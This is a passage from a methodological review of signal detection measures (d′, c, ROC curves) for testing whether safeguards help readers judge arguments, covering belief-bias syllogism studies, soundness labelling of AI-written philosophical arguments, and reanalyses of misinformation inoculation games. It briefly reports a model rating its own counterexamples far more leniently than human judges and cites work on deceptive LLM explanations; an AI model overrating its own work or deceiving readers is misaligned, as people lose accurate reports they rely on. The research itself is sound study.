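Rotello and Heit got the same pattern from an experiment that didn't involve belief. Dubé's team had given two groups the same abstract syllogisms, half of them valid, but told one group that 85% were valid and the other that 15% were. If we label the first group's answers "believable" and the second group's "unbelievable", accuracy is 74% when the label agrees with the argument's validity (valid and "believable", or invalid and "unbelievable") and 44% when the two conflict. Researchers who compare AI arguments that readers agree with and ones they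 disagree with could make the same mistake.

### The threshold model

In 2000, Klauer, Musch and Naumer had proposed a rival model that has no bell curves. As Winiger, Singmann and Kellen (2018) explain in *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets*, it assumes that a reader works out the right answer with probability r. Otherwise the reader has no information at all and guesses "valid" with probability g. If r is the same for valid and invalid arguments, then:

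H = r + (1 − r)g

F = (1 − r)g

Subtracting the second line from the first gives H − F = r. A more lenient reader has a higher g but the same r, so the ROC is a straight line and H − F is the right measure of reasoning. Which score to use therefore depends on the shape of the ROC. A change in leniency alone can change d′ if the ROC is straight, and H − F if it is curved.

Klauer and Kellen replied to Dubé's team in 2011, arguing that the confidence ratings might produce the curve in the ROC. A reader who has worked out the answer may still choose "moderately confident", and one who is guessing may choose "very confident". If people use the ratings this way, the threshold model also predicts a curved ROC. They also argued that the ROC for plain valid/invalid answers is straight, and that their version of the threshold model fitted the 2010 data somewhat better than signal detection theory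 did. On their analysis, belief affects both reasoning and response bias.

Dubé, Rotello and Heit replied with simulations, arguing that the threshold model fitted better only because it was more flexible, according to *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014). A flexible model can fit almost any set of answers, even answers produced by a different process, so a slightly better fit is weak evidence for it.

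To plot an ROC from yes/no answers, the experimenter has to make people stricter or more lenient, for example by paying them more for one kind of correct answer. But people shift their cut-offs only a little in response, so the points are too close together to show whether they lie on a line or a curve. Their discrimination might also change with the incentives, and then the points would not belong to a single ROC.

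### Twenty-two studies in one analysis

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2018) is a meta-analysis of the confidence-rating studies, and its authors include Kellen and Dubé, from opposite sides of the dispute. It pools the individual answers of 993 people in 22 studies, four of them unpublished. Its hierarchical Bayesian model estimates separate values for each person, form of syllogism and study, and how much those values vary. The model combines each person's few answers with information from everyone else's.

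They did this because averaging can distort the results. Suppose two people each have a d′ of 1. One is strict and accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, and the other is lenient and accepts 84% and 50%. Their average rates are 57% and 28%, which give a d′ of only 0.76. Similarly, if a warning in a study of safeguards made some readers much stricter and had no effect on others, d′ calculated from the group's average rates could fall even though nobody had become worse at judging arguments.

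In the meta-analysis, the believability of the conclusion made almost no difference to discrimination. The average d_a (the version of d′ that allows for distributions of unequal width) was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the 95% intervals overlapped almost completely. The Bayes factor was about 7 in favour of no difference.

The meta-analysis also found evidence that ratings of valid and invalid syllogisms produce curves of equal width. The curve for valid syllogisms was 1.06 times as wide as the curve for invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, and 1.09 times as wide when they were unbelievable. Both intervals included 1, and the Bayes factors favoured equal widths by about 17 and 12. When the researchers deliberately ignored the differences between people, the ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21, which probably explains why earlier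 studies had found unequal widths. The main exception was a study with easy syllogisms, where people got nearly everything right.

The researchers tested this in a new online experiment with a target of 125 participants. In some trials, people picked the one valid syllogism from a set of two, three or four, and in others they picked the one invalid syllogism. If the ROC is symmetrical, as it is when the curves are equally wide, the two tasks should be equally hard. In sets of two, three and four, people found the valid syllogism 64%, 43% and 38% of the time, and the invalid one 60%, 43% and 34% of the time. The Bayes factor was about 70 in favour of no difference between the tasks.

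These results support using plain d′ for yes/no judgments of syllogisms, but they don't settle the debate over the threshold model. The straight line that model predicts is also symmetrical when r is the same for valid and invalid arguments, so the new experiment can't show whether the data follow a line or a curve. The researchers also did not fit a threshold model to the 22 studies. They showed that signal detection theory describes the ratings well, but not that other models fail to.

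The arguments people get from chatbots are also very different from these syllogisms. The 22 studies used only 17 forms of syllogism. Longer arguments probably vary more in difficulty, and mixing easy and hard items can make the curves look unequal in width even if they aren't. In one of the meta-analysis's examples, every curve has the same width, but half the valid arguments have a d′ of 3 and half have a d′ of 1. If a researcher pools them, the valid curve seems to be 1.32 times as wide as the invalid one. A study of AI arguments would therefore need either to use a model that allows for differences between items or to collect ratings and use d_a.

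### Differences between people

Belief made almost no difference to discrimination on average, but it did for some people. In the largest of the 22 studies, 182 people had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, how long do 5 workers need to make 5 widgets? Many people say 5 days, but the answer is 100 days, because each worker takes 100 days to make one widget.

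The 111 people who got at least one question right had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The other 71 had a d′ of 0.49 and 0.55, so believability made little difference to them. The theories from before 2010 may therefore be right about reflective people, who reason better when they doubt the conclusion. The researchers call this pattern far from clear-cut. A doctoral thesis, *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias* (2013), also linked the effect to thinking style and cognitive ability. Four of its experiments used forced choices between arguments, and the results fitted the idea that people reason better about conclusions they doubt.

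Trippas and colleagues also found an effect of belief on accuracy. Their experiment resembles a test of a safeguard, because earlier research had suggested that a hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully. Each of 76 students judged 64 syllogisms, and half of the students read them in small, pale grey script. These students did worse, with an average d_a of 0.51 compared with 0.92 for those given a clear font. The font had no detectable effect on how much belief moved the criterion, though the evidence for this was weak. Across both groups, d_a was 0.76 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.57 for believable ones (p = .006).

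### Stricter readers or weaker arguments?

Even if Dubé's team was right that belief changes c but not d′, this could have two explanations. The team concluded that people demand less of an argument when they believe its conclusion, which would move the cut-off. But a believable conclusion might instead make valid and invalid arguments alike seem stronger, which would move both curves. Ben's answers after his warning could also reflect a shift in either the cut-off or the curves.

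A little algebra shows why the answers cannot tell us which is right. Put the peak of the invalid curve at 0, the peak of the valid curve at d′, and the cut-off at t. Then:

z(H) = d′ − t

z(F) = −t

If every argument seems weaker by an amount k, both peaks move down by k, so z(H) becomes d′ − k − t and z(F) becomes −k − t. If the arguments seem as strong as before but the reader raises the cut-off from t to t + k, we get the same expressions. Either way, d′ stays the same and c rises by k, so we can't tell from the data which change happened. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Testing more arguments doesn't help, and neither does collecting confidence ratings, because all the cut-offs can move by k together.

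Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to avoid the problem by changing the experiment. Most studies mix believable and unbelievable arguments, so a person whose criterion depends on belief would have to change it from one argument to the next. Research on memory suggests that people often don't do this, which supports the idea that believable arguments seem stronger. The researchers therefore gave one group of students only believable arguments and another only unbelievable ones.

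They reasoned that each group would set its cut-off to suit the arguments in front of it. If believable arguments merely seem stronger, both groups should place their cut-offs at the same point relative to their curves for valid and invalid arguments, and so accept the same shares of each. If people demand less of believable conclusions, those shares should differ between the groups, as they do between believable and unbelievable arguments in a mixed list.

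They ran both versions, with 38 students in the mixed version and 40 and 39 in the two separate groups. The conclusions included "some drinks are not beers" (believable) and "some beers are not drinks" (unbelievable). The premises linked the two categories with a made-up word, such as "krabbers", so that students would have no opinion about the premises. The table gives the acceptance rates and the d′ and c calculated from them.

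| | Valid accepted (H) | Invalid accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed list, believable | 83% | 56% | 0.80 | −0.55 |
| Mixed list, unbelievable | 71% | 37% | 0.89 | −0.11 |
| Believable only | 82% | 58% | 0.71 | −0.56 |
| Unbelievable only | 75% | 34% | 1.09 | −0.13 |

The gap in c was 0.44 in the mixed list and 0.43 between the separate groups. Stephens and colleagues concluded that belief moves the criterion. Their journal article, *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019), repeats this conclusion but says that belief bias "primarily" reflects response bias.

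They also changed the model to match the task, in which students first answered "valid" or "invalid" and then rated their confidence from 50 to 100. ROC curves from this kind of task often have a kink where the least confident "valid" answers meet the least confident "invalid" ones, and the standard model doesn't predict it. In their two-step model, the reader first compares the argument's strength with the cut-off, then bases the confidence rating on a noisy memory of that strength, which may include further evidence that came to mind in the meantime.

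In this model the two explanations now make different predictions, so data could in principle separate them, but the data from the mixed list did not. A version in which believable arguments seem stronger fitted adequately (p = .07, where a low value means a poor fit), and a version in which the criterion could move did no better on the same test (p = .03). The case for a moving criterion therefore depends on the data from the separate groups.

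That case has two weak points. First, it assumes that people set their cut-off to suit the arguments they are given. All the students began with the same instructions and the same four abstract practice problems, and they may have formed a sense of "convincing enough" there and kept it. If so, believable arguments that merely seemed stronger would also have produced a difference between the groups. Second, the rates for the separate groups give quite different values of d′, 0.71 and 1.09. The researchers found no difference in discrimination (p = .97), but that result depends on their two-step model being right.

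Winiger and colleagues added the answer "I don't know" to "yes" and "no" and fitted a threshold model to the answers of 354 people online. They found strong evidence that people guess "yes" more often when the conclusion is believable. The evidence on whether believability affects reasoning was inconclusive, with Bayes factors between 1 and 2 for both valid and invalid arguments. Threshold models avoid the identification problem because they have separate parameters for reasoning and guessing. But this model assumes that reasoning never leads to a wrong answer, so it treats a "yes" reached by bad reasoning as a guess. The guessing parameter therefore mixes bad reasoning with a readiness to agree.

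### What a change in c shows about a safeguard

If c rises when readers see a warning, they have become less willing to accept arguments, but this does not necessarily mean that they now distrust AI. They may have the same opinion of AI as before and only want a better argument before they agree. To show that a warning changed people's attitudes, researchers have to measure those attitudes separately, for instance by asking about them.

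Showing the warning to only one group still doesn't reveal whether it made readers stricter. Stephens and colleagues could draw a conclusion from separate groups because each group read different arguments and could adjust to them. In a study of a warning, both groups read the same arguments. If the warning makes every argument seem weaker and readers don't adjust their cut-off to match, they will accept fewer arguments, just as they would if they had become stricter.

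## How can one decide which test arguments are sound, especially in philosophy?

To calculate hit and false-alarm rates, a researcher must first label every argument as sound or unsound. In a memory experiment, the researcher knows which faces participants have seen before because the researcher chose them. A researcher testing judgments of arguments rarely has such a record and has to use a stand-in for soundness, so d′ measures how well readers detect whatever the stand-in tracks.

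| Source of the label | What "sound" means in the study | What the label can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal syllogisms | The conclusion follows from the premises | False premises |
| Questions with known answers | The argument reaches the correct answer | Bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer |
| Matched pairs | This version has no planted fallacy | Flaws that nobody planted |
| Expert panels | The experts agree that the argument is good | Mistakes that the experts share |

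Syllogisms have the most reliable labels, because one can prove whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But they test only whether people can judge validity, and a valid argument is unsound if a premise is false. For example, an AI giving advice about a lease may reason correctly from a clause that isn't in the lease.

When a question has a known answer, the researcher can label an argument by the answer it reaches. A wrong answer proves that something in the argument is wrong, but an unsound argument can still reach the right answer. For example, someone might argue that 16/64 equals 1/4 because you can cross out the 6 in each number. The answer is correct, but the same method would turn 13/35 into 1/5. If this argument is labeled sound, a careful reader who rejects it scores a miss, and a reader who accepts it only because they already know the answer scores a hit. Danry, Pataranutaporn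 and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, avoided this problem by looking at the truth of a headline and the validity of the AI's explanation separately.

A matched pair consists of two versions of an argument, one of which has a flaw that the other lacks. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) used a loose form of this method. For each of 48 news articles, it used one reader comment that contained a fallacy and one that did not. The fallacies were of eight common types, such as the slippery slope and the appeal to majority. Each participant saw 32 articles with one comment apiece. A comment without a fallacy label could still have a false premise, and two comments on the same article differ in content and wording.

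Some of the fallacy labels are questionable. One comment, labelled "appeal to tradition", says that fear of snakes has saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. But if the fear really has saved lives, that is a reason to keep it. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that fallacies often depend on unstated assumptions. In its example, someone calls a candidate unsuitable because a friend of the candidate was involved in scandals. The paper uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model to split the argument into its claim (the candidate is unsuitable), its grounds (the friend's scandals) and its warrant, the assumption that connects them. The flaw is in the warrant, which is that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate. The warrant would be much more plausible if the candidate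 had put that friend in charge of campaign money. A researcher who plants a fallacy therefore has to give readers enough context to see that it is one.

Language models can produce the versions quickly, but people have to check them. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, annotators judged that the emotional rewriting had preserved the original fallacious reasoning in 89% of cases, so about one in nine rewritten arguments may no longer have contained the fallacy they were labeled with.

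### Valid arguments with disputed premises

In philosophy, a computer can often check validity while the premises remain in dispute. In his ontological argument, for example, Kurt Gödel tried to derive the existence of God from axioms about "positive" properties. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs that the axioms in Gödel's 1970 manuscript contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so the argument is valid, but it cannot be sound because its premises cannot all be true.

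The logician Dana Scott made a small change that removed the contradiction. According to *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019), Scott's axioms imply that there is only one possible world, so whatever is true is necessarily true. Someone who believes that things could have gone differently has a reason to reject one of the axioms, but someone else could accept them and conclude that everything is determined. Computers can't determine who is right. Validity can also depend on the choice of logic. When the researchers used two weaker logics of possibility and necessity, a search program found countermodels to one of the theorems in Scott's version.

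Logic can prove some arguments unsound, but it can prove an argument sound only if nobody disputes the premises. Even calling an argument invalid requires positive evidence, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026), which examines arguments from Spinoza, recommends backing such claims with a counter-model, a situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. An earlier draft instead used a trivial theorem with an impressive name, which a reader could have mistaken for a proof that the conclusion did not follow.

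Researchers can avoid disputes over premises by asking readers only whether the conclusion follows from them. Otherwise, a reader who rejects the argument that nobody knows Clinton won in 2016, because they think people can know false things, would be marked wrong for holding a minority view in philosophy. But a test with this instruction doesn't measure how well readers question premises, which is a large part of judging a real argument.

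Another approach is to divide the argument into numbered steps and ask the reader whether each one follows from what came before. A reader who rejects a premise can still accept the inferences from it. Each label has to come from checking the step itself, though, as *FaithSieve* (2026) explains for mathematical proofs. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, proving that a implies c does not show that either step is correct. For example, someone might argue that a number is divisible by six, so it is divisible by four, so it is even. A program that checks only whether the first statement implies the last would approve this argument, although its first step is wrong.

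A study can limit itself to flaws that specialists on both sides concede, whether in premises or in inferences. For example, a moral relativist can agree that the Cultural Differences Argument is invalid and still think its conclusion is true. The second premise of the Provability Argument is a worse choice, because a relativist may well defend it. Readers' d′ would then measure how well they distinguish arguments with a conceded flaw from arguments without one. Some arguments without a conceded flaw may still be unsound, so a reader who rejects them is not necessarily mistaken.

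### Do experts agree about AI-written philosophical arguments?

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, argue that philosophers can agree about arguments more easily than about conclusions. They collected 951 critiques, 478 of them written by language models, of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions. The most important are centrality (how much the text depends on the claim the critique attacks) and strength (how well the attack succeeds).

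One of the texts is a supposed derivation of an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a poor objection because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1. They could agree on these ratings without agreeing about whether some other argument could get from "is" to "ought".

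To measure agreement, at least four people rated each of 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three remained. One was about how to interpret a text, another was about whether the text had already taken the objection into account, and the third was about an intuition. The critique in the third case compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth. According to the critique, it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. The overall ratings of this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.

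Cooper and colleagues also report that raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. A test that uses conceded flaws needs this kind of agreement, but the evidence comes from a single case, and the raters were mostly collaborators on the same project. Philosophers from rival schools might agree less.

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, found much weaker agreement without discussion. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 for counterexamples to definitions, and they and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of them. Everyone accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "a game is an activity done for fun", and rejected a farm two miles from the next one as a counterexample to defining "neighbor" as someone in close proximity. Two miles can be close in the countryside.

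The judges disagreed on other cases, and pairs of judges agreed on 57% to 78% of the items. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, where 0 means two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree.

The human judges accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, while Claude, judging its own work, accepted 60%. These figures imply that Claude accepted about 88% of the counterexamples that a human judge accepted and 47% of those that a human judge rejected. If the human judgments were correct, Claude would have a d′ of 1.22 and a c of −0.54, meaning that it can tell sound counterexamples from unsound ones but is lenient. Labellers have response biases too, so a study that used Claude's labels would count as sound many arguments that most philosophers would reject.

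Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be low even when raters agree on most items, because it depends on how common each label is. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of expert scientists judged whether 908 criticisms of research papers were correct. They agreed on 85.8% of them, but kappa was only 0.28. The experts judged most of the criticisms correct, and two raters who each said "correct" about 89% of the time would agree on about 80% by chance. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.82 for the same answers. A study should publish each expert's label for each argument, so that readers can see how many labels are in doubt.

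### Dropping disputed items or modelling them

The simplest remedy is to drop arguments on which the experts disagree. RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* describes moral arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and expert reviewers kept roughly two-thirds of them as well-posed. But dropping disputed items can also remove what a study most needs. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), two teachers scored students' argumentative essays on five traits, and the researchers dropped two traits because the teachers agreed on them no more often than chance predicts. One was the use of evidence, which bears directly on whether premises are true.

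Dropping disputed items also leaves the clearest ones, and a safeguard that helps with obvious flaws may not help with subtle ones. Cooper and colleagues found that ratings of strength were hardest to determine between about 0.2 and 0.8. A researcher who keeps only critiques outside that range will have better labels but an easier test.

The alternative is to keep disputed items and treat their labels as uncertain. If four of five experts call an argument sound, the analysis can give it an 80% chance of being sound. A more complex model can estimate how strict each expert is, so that one lenient judge does not have too much influence on the result. Researchers can also use "contested" as a third label. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) does something similar for a debate about whether numbers are particular sets. A checking program records that two arguments rebut each other and leaves the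 dispute unresolved. Readers' answers to contested items could show whether a safeguard makes readers stricter, but those answers cannot be used to calculate d′.

*Beyond Agreement* (2025) argues that agreement on the labels used in educational AI is not the same as truth. People can also disagree about a question that has an answer. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* says its author knows the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability, though other philosophers reject that answer. He may be right, but a test that marked those philosophers as poor reasoners would be measuring whether they share his view.

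Disputed subjects also contain questions with definite answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a benchmark about decisions in which someone has predicted what you will do or you interact with copies of yourself. It separates 407 questions with correct answers from 130 that measure attitudes. According to Epoch AI, the attitude questions include whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, on which decision theorists disagree. A study of safeguards could use the same division.

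### What wrong labels do to d′

Take again the reader with a d′ of 0.84, who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 50% of unsound ones. Now suppose that 10% of the arguments labelled sound are really unsound, and 10% of those labelled unsound are really sound. If the reader treats the mislabelled arguments like others of their true kind, the observed rates are:

H = 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77

F = 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53

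These give a d′ of 0.74 − 0.08 = 0.66. The reader seems about a fifth worse at judging arguments than they really are. The table applies the same error to Safeguards A and B.

| | True H | True F | True d′ | Observed H | Observed F | Observed d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | 77% | 53% | 0.66 |
| Safeguard A | 62.4% | 30% | 0.84 | 59.2% | 33.2% | 0.66 |
| Safeguard B | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | 75% | 35% | 1.06 |

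Safeguard A still has no effect on d′, but the gain from Safeguard B shrinks from 0.52 to 0.40, so a study needs more data to detect it. The observed hit rate falls from 77% to 75% under B, even though the reader accepts as many sound arguments as before, because the reader has become better at rejecting unsound arguments, including those mislabeled as sound. Even a perfect reader would have an observed hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a d′ of only 2.56. The criterion hardly changes in any of these cases.

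If the researcher knows the error rate, e, and it is the same for both labels, the true rates can be recovered:

H = [(1 − e) × observed H − e × observed F] / (1 − 2e)

F = [(1 − e) × observed F − e × observed H] / (1 − 2e)

With e at 0.1, correcting the observed rates of 77% and 53% gives 80% and 50%. This correction works only if readers respond to mislabelled arguments as they do to correctly labelled ones of the same kind, and they may not. Many readers will probably miss a flaw that the researcher missed. Suppose readers accept 80% of these subtly flawed arguments, and a safeguard then teaches them to find the flaws, so that they accept only 30%. If these arguments make up 10% of the set labelled sound, the observed hit rate will fall from 80% to 75%. The safeguard will seem to make people reject more sound arguments, when it has actually helped them find errors that the researcher missed.

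In philosophy, more than 10% of the labels may well be wrong. Epoch AI reports that the newer version of the Cooper dataset has 1,461 arguments, and that a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with the experts' at only about 0.85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves and a researcher labelled the higher-rated half of the arguments "sound" and the rest "unsound", about 18% of the labels would be wrong. A reader with a true d′ of 0.84 would then appear to have a d′ of about 0.53. Leaving out arguments rated near the middle of the scale would reduce the error.

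### Believability, length and fluency

Even with good labels, a test can mislead if the sound arguments differ from the unsound ones in some other obvious way. Readers tend to accept conclusions they already believe, so they will look like better reasoners than they are if the sound arguments have more believable conclusions. Suppose a reader ignores the reasoning and accepts 80% of arguments with believable conclusions and 30% of the others. If three-quarters of the sound arguments and one-quarter of the unsound ones have believable conclusions, the reader's H will be 67.5% and F will be 42.5%, which gives a d′ of 0.64 even though the reader never judged the reasoning.

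The remedy is to give half the sound arguments and half the unsound ones conclusions that readers find believable. The reader in this example would then accept 55% of each kind and have a d′ of 0. A sound argument with a hard-to-believe conclusion might show that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. The argument about 16/64 could serve as an unsound one with a believable conclusion.

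Length and style can have the same effect. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques in their dataset are disproportionately weak, and that their own long critiques are almost always strong. The raters did not see who had written a critique, but they could often tell. If a study used these critiques unchanged, people could score well by preferring long ones or by rejecting anything that sounded like a chatbot. A warning about AI might then seem to improve d′ because it made readers suspicious of that style.

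Writing both versions of a pair in the same style and at the same length removes most of this problem. A researcher can test whether fluency itself misleads readers by making a plain and a polished version of each argument, sound or unsound. Someone then has to check that the polishing has not removed or added a flaw. Adding a personal story, for instance, may turn a bare assertion into an argument from a single case.

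### Difficulty and the choice of flaws

A safeguard cannot raise d′ if readers already find every flaw, and it may not raise d′ if the flaws are too hard for anyone to find. In a test with ten arguments of each kind, the highest possible d′ is 3.38 after the usual correction for extreme rates, which a reader reaches by judging every argument correctly. If d′ is near 0 both with and without a safeguard, that may mean only that the readers lacked the knowledge to judge the arguments. A pilot study without a safeguard can show which arguments to replace. Readers with a d′ of about 1 and no bias are right 69% of the time, which leaves room for them to get better or worse.

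To select hard items, Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques with language models and added some of those on which their best AI judges disagreed. This works well for finding cases that are hard for AI judges, but it could bias the test against a safeguard that uses an AI critic, because it favours arguments that such a critic may get wrong.

The results also depend on which flaws the test contains. Suppose a short lesson teaches people to spot false dilemmas, so that they accept 10% of arguments with that flaw instead of 50%. They still accept half of the arguments with other flaws and 80% of the sound ones. If false dilemmas make up half of the unsound arguments, F falls to 30% and d′ rises from 0.84 to 1.37. If they make up a tenth, F falls only to 46% and d′ rises to 0.94. The lesson changes people's judgments in the same way in both tests, so a study should report d′ for each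 type of flaw and include some types that the safeguard does not cover.

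## What happened when safeguards against false news were tested this way?

Psychologists have used d′, c and ROC curves to evaluate many safeguards against false news. News is easier to label than arguments, because fact-checkers have already sorted many news items into true and false. In these studies, a hit means accepting a true item and a false alarm means accepting a false one. Researchers often report effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and is not the same as d′. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

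### Doubt before any safeguard

Making people more suspicious would help most if they started out too trusting. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged 2,167 news items. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, and the average gap was large (d = 1.12).

People also doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated true items about 0.60 on average and false ones about 0.36. Perfect ratings would be 1 and 0, so they were off by about 0.40 on true items and 0.36 on false ones. In the full analysis, the effect size for this bias towards doubt was d = 0.32. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to raise acceptance of true news than to lower acceptance of false news.

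The analysis relied mainly on average ratings, which mix sensitivity with bias, but its main findings held when d′ and c were calculated for the studies that had individual answers. The leaning towards doubt was less stable across rating scales: d was 0.51 in studies using a four-point scale, 0.22 in studies using a yes-or-no question, and almost 0 in studies using a seven-point scale. The studies also differed in other ways, so the scale may not be the cause, but the figure of 0.32 could easily have been higher or lower if researchers had used other scales.

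### The Bad News game

Higham and colleagues reanalysed data from Bad News, a free game in which players run a fake news site and try to win followers without losing credibility. Over about 15 minutes, players use six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories, and earn a badge for each one. More than a million people have played the game. It is based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. According to the theory, exposure to a weakened persuasive attack prepares people to resist a stronger one later. Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation, works in much the same way and is supported by the UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization.

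In the first large test, published by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden in 2019, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of five posts before and after the game. Ratings of the three false posts fell (d of at least 0.30), while those of the two true posts hardly changed (d of at most 0.04). The researchers concluded that the game helps people resist misinformation.

Some later researchers paid less attention to true news. Melisa Basol and her colleagues collected ratings of true items in 2020 but did not report them, and Rakoen Maertens and his colleagues (2020) left theirs out of the main analysis. Maertens's supplementary tables show that the average rating of true news among 58 people who played Bad News fell from 5.71 before the game to 5.30 after it, on a seven-point scale. The team says that it had too few true items for a reliable measure, and that ratings of true news rose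 in a related study.

Reviews of this research have the same gap. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants. Prebunking means refuting misinformation before people meet it. The review's two outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and how likely they are to share it, so it has no hit rate. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) analyses 42 studies, of which 31 measured belief in false information, 26 measured belief in true information, and only 12 reported a score for the difference.

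### The first reanalysis

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed the raw data from five papers, one on the game Go Viral! and four on Bad News. It calculated an AUC and a B″D for each participant before and after the game. Some of the experiments had a control group that played Tetris or did nothing. The table shows the average change, as Cohen's d, for eight groups that played Bad News or Go Viral! and five control groups.

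| | Change in AUC (sensitivity) | Change in B″D (strictness) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News or Go Viral! | +0.17 | +0.57 |
| Tetris or nothing | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Difference | +0.08 (p = .61) | +0.41 (p = .01) |

Players of the two games became stricter about all news. Their AUC rose a little, but the control groups' AUC rose too, and the difference between the increases could easily be due to chance. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compare these results with a 2020 study by Katherine Clayton and her colleagues, in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

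AUC did rise in the 2019 data, from 0.88 to 0.91, and with 13,564 players in the reanalysis, the gain was very unlikely to be due to chance. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the gain to the choice of posts. The true posts were about major news events and the original researchers had made up the false ones, so players rated the true posts close to the top of the scale even before the game.

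A ceiling like this can raise AUC when people only become more suspicious. Suppose a player finds a true post far more believable than a false one but rates both 7. The tie counts as half a correct pair. If the player then grows more suspicious of everything, the false post may drop to 6 while the true one stays at 7. The pair now counts as fully correct, although the player could already tell which post was more believable.

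A week after playing Go Viral!, people distinguished true posts from false ones better than before, but so did people who had played Tetris. The follow-up test used new posts, which were probably easier to tell apart. Without the Tetris group, the researchers could have credited Go Viral! with the improvement.

How much stricter players became also depended on the choice of posts. In one Bad News experiment from 2020, average B″D rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on one set of posts but only from 0.14 to 0.17 on another. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest that players are more likely to become stricter when the posts are ambiguous. In the data from Maertens's team, the increase in strictness disappeared after nine weeks unless people had taken repeated tests in the meantime.

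The title of the reanalysis says that the games "do not improve" discrimination, which is stronger than the pooled result supports. The reported difference of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. The games might have reduced discrimination slightly or improved it moderately. A separate group's results are consistent with the reanalysis, though. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, Graham and colleagues tested 353 Canadian undergraduates in 2023, with a control group, and found that Bad News made them stricter but no better at telling true from false.

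### A larger reanalysis with the opposite result

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using a hierarchical Bayesian model, as in the meta-analysis of syllogism studies. One of the colleagues, van der Linden, helped run the first large test of Bad News. They report that both games and videos improved discrimination, and that neither made people more sceptical or more credulous overall. Stafford describes their main graph, in which the ROC curve for trained people bows further towards the top left than the control group's curve at every level of strictness.

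The two reanalyses' results on sensitivity are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. The first estimated a small gain with a wide margin of error, so it could have missed a real gain that a larger set of experiments then detected. The reanalyses conflict more seriously about bias. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that the games made people clearly stricter than the control groups, while Simchon and colleagues found no such change.

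The two teams analysed different sets of studies. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched for papers in March 2022 and included only games, while Simchon and colleagues also included videos, which typically teach one manipulation technique at a time. But the videos can't fully explain the disagreement, because Simchon and colleagues report better discrimination and no added bias for the games too.

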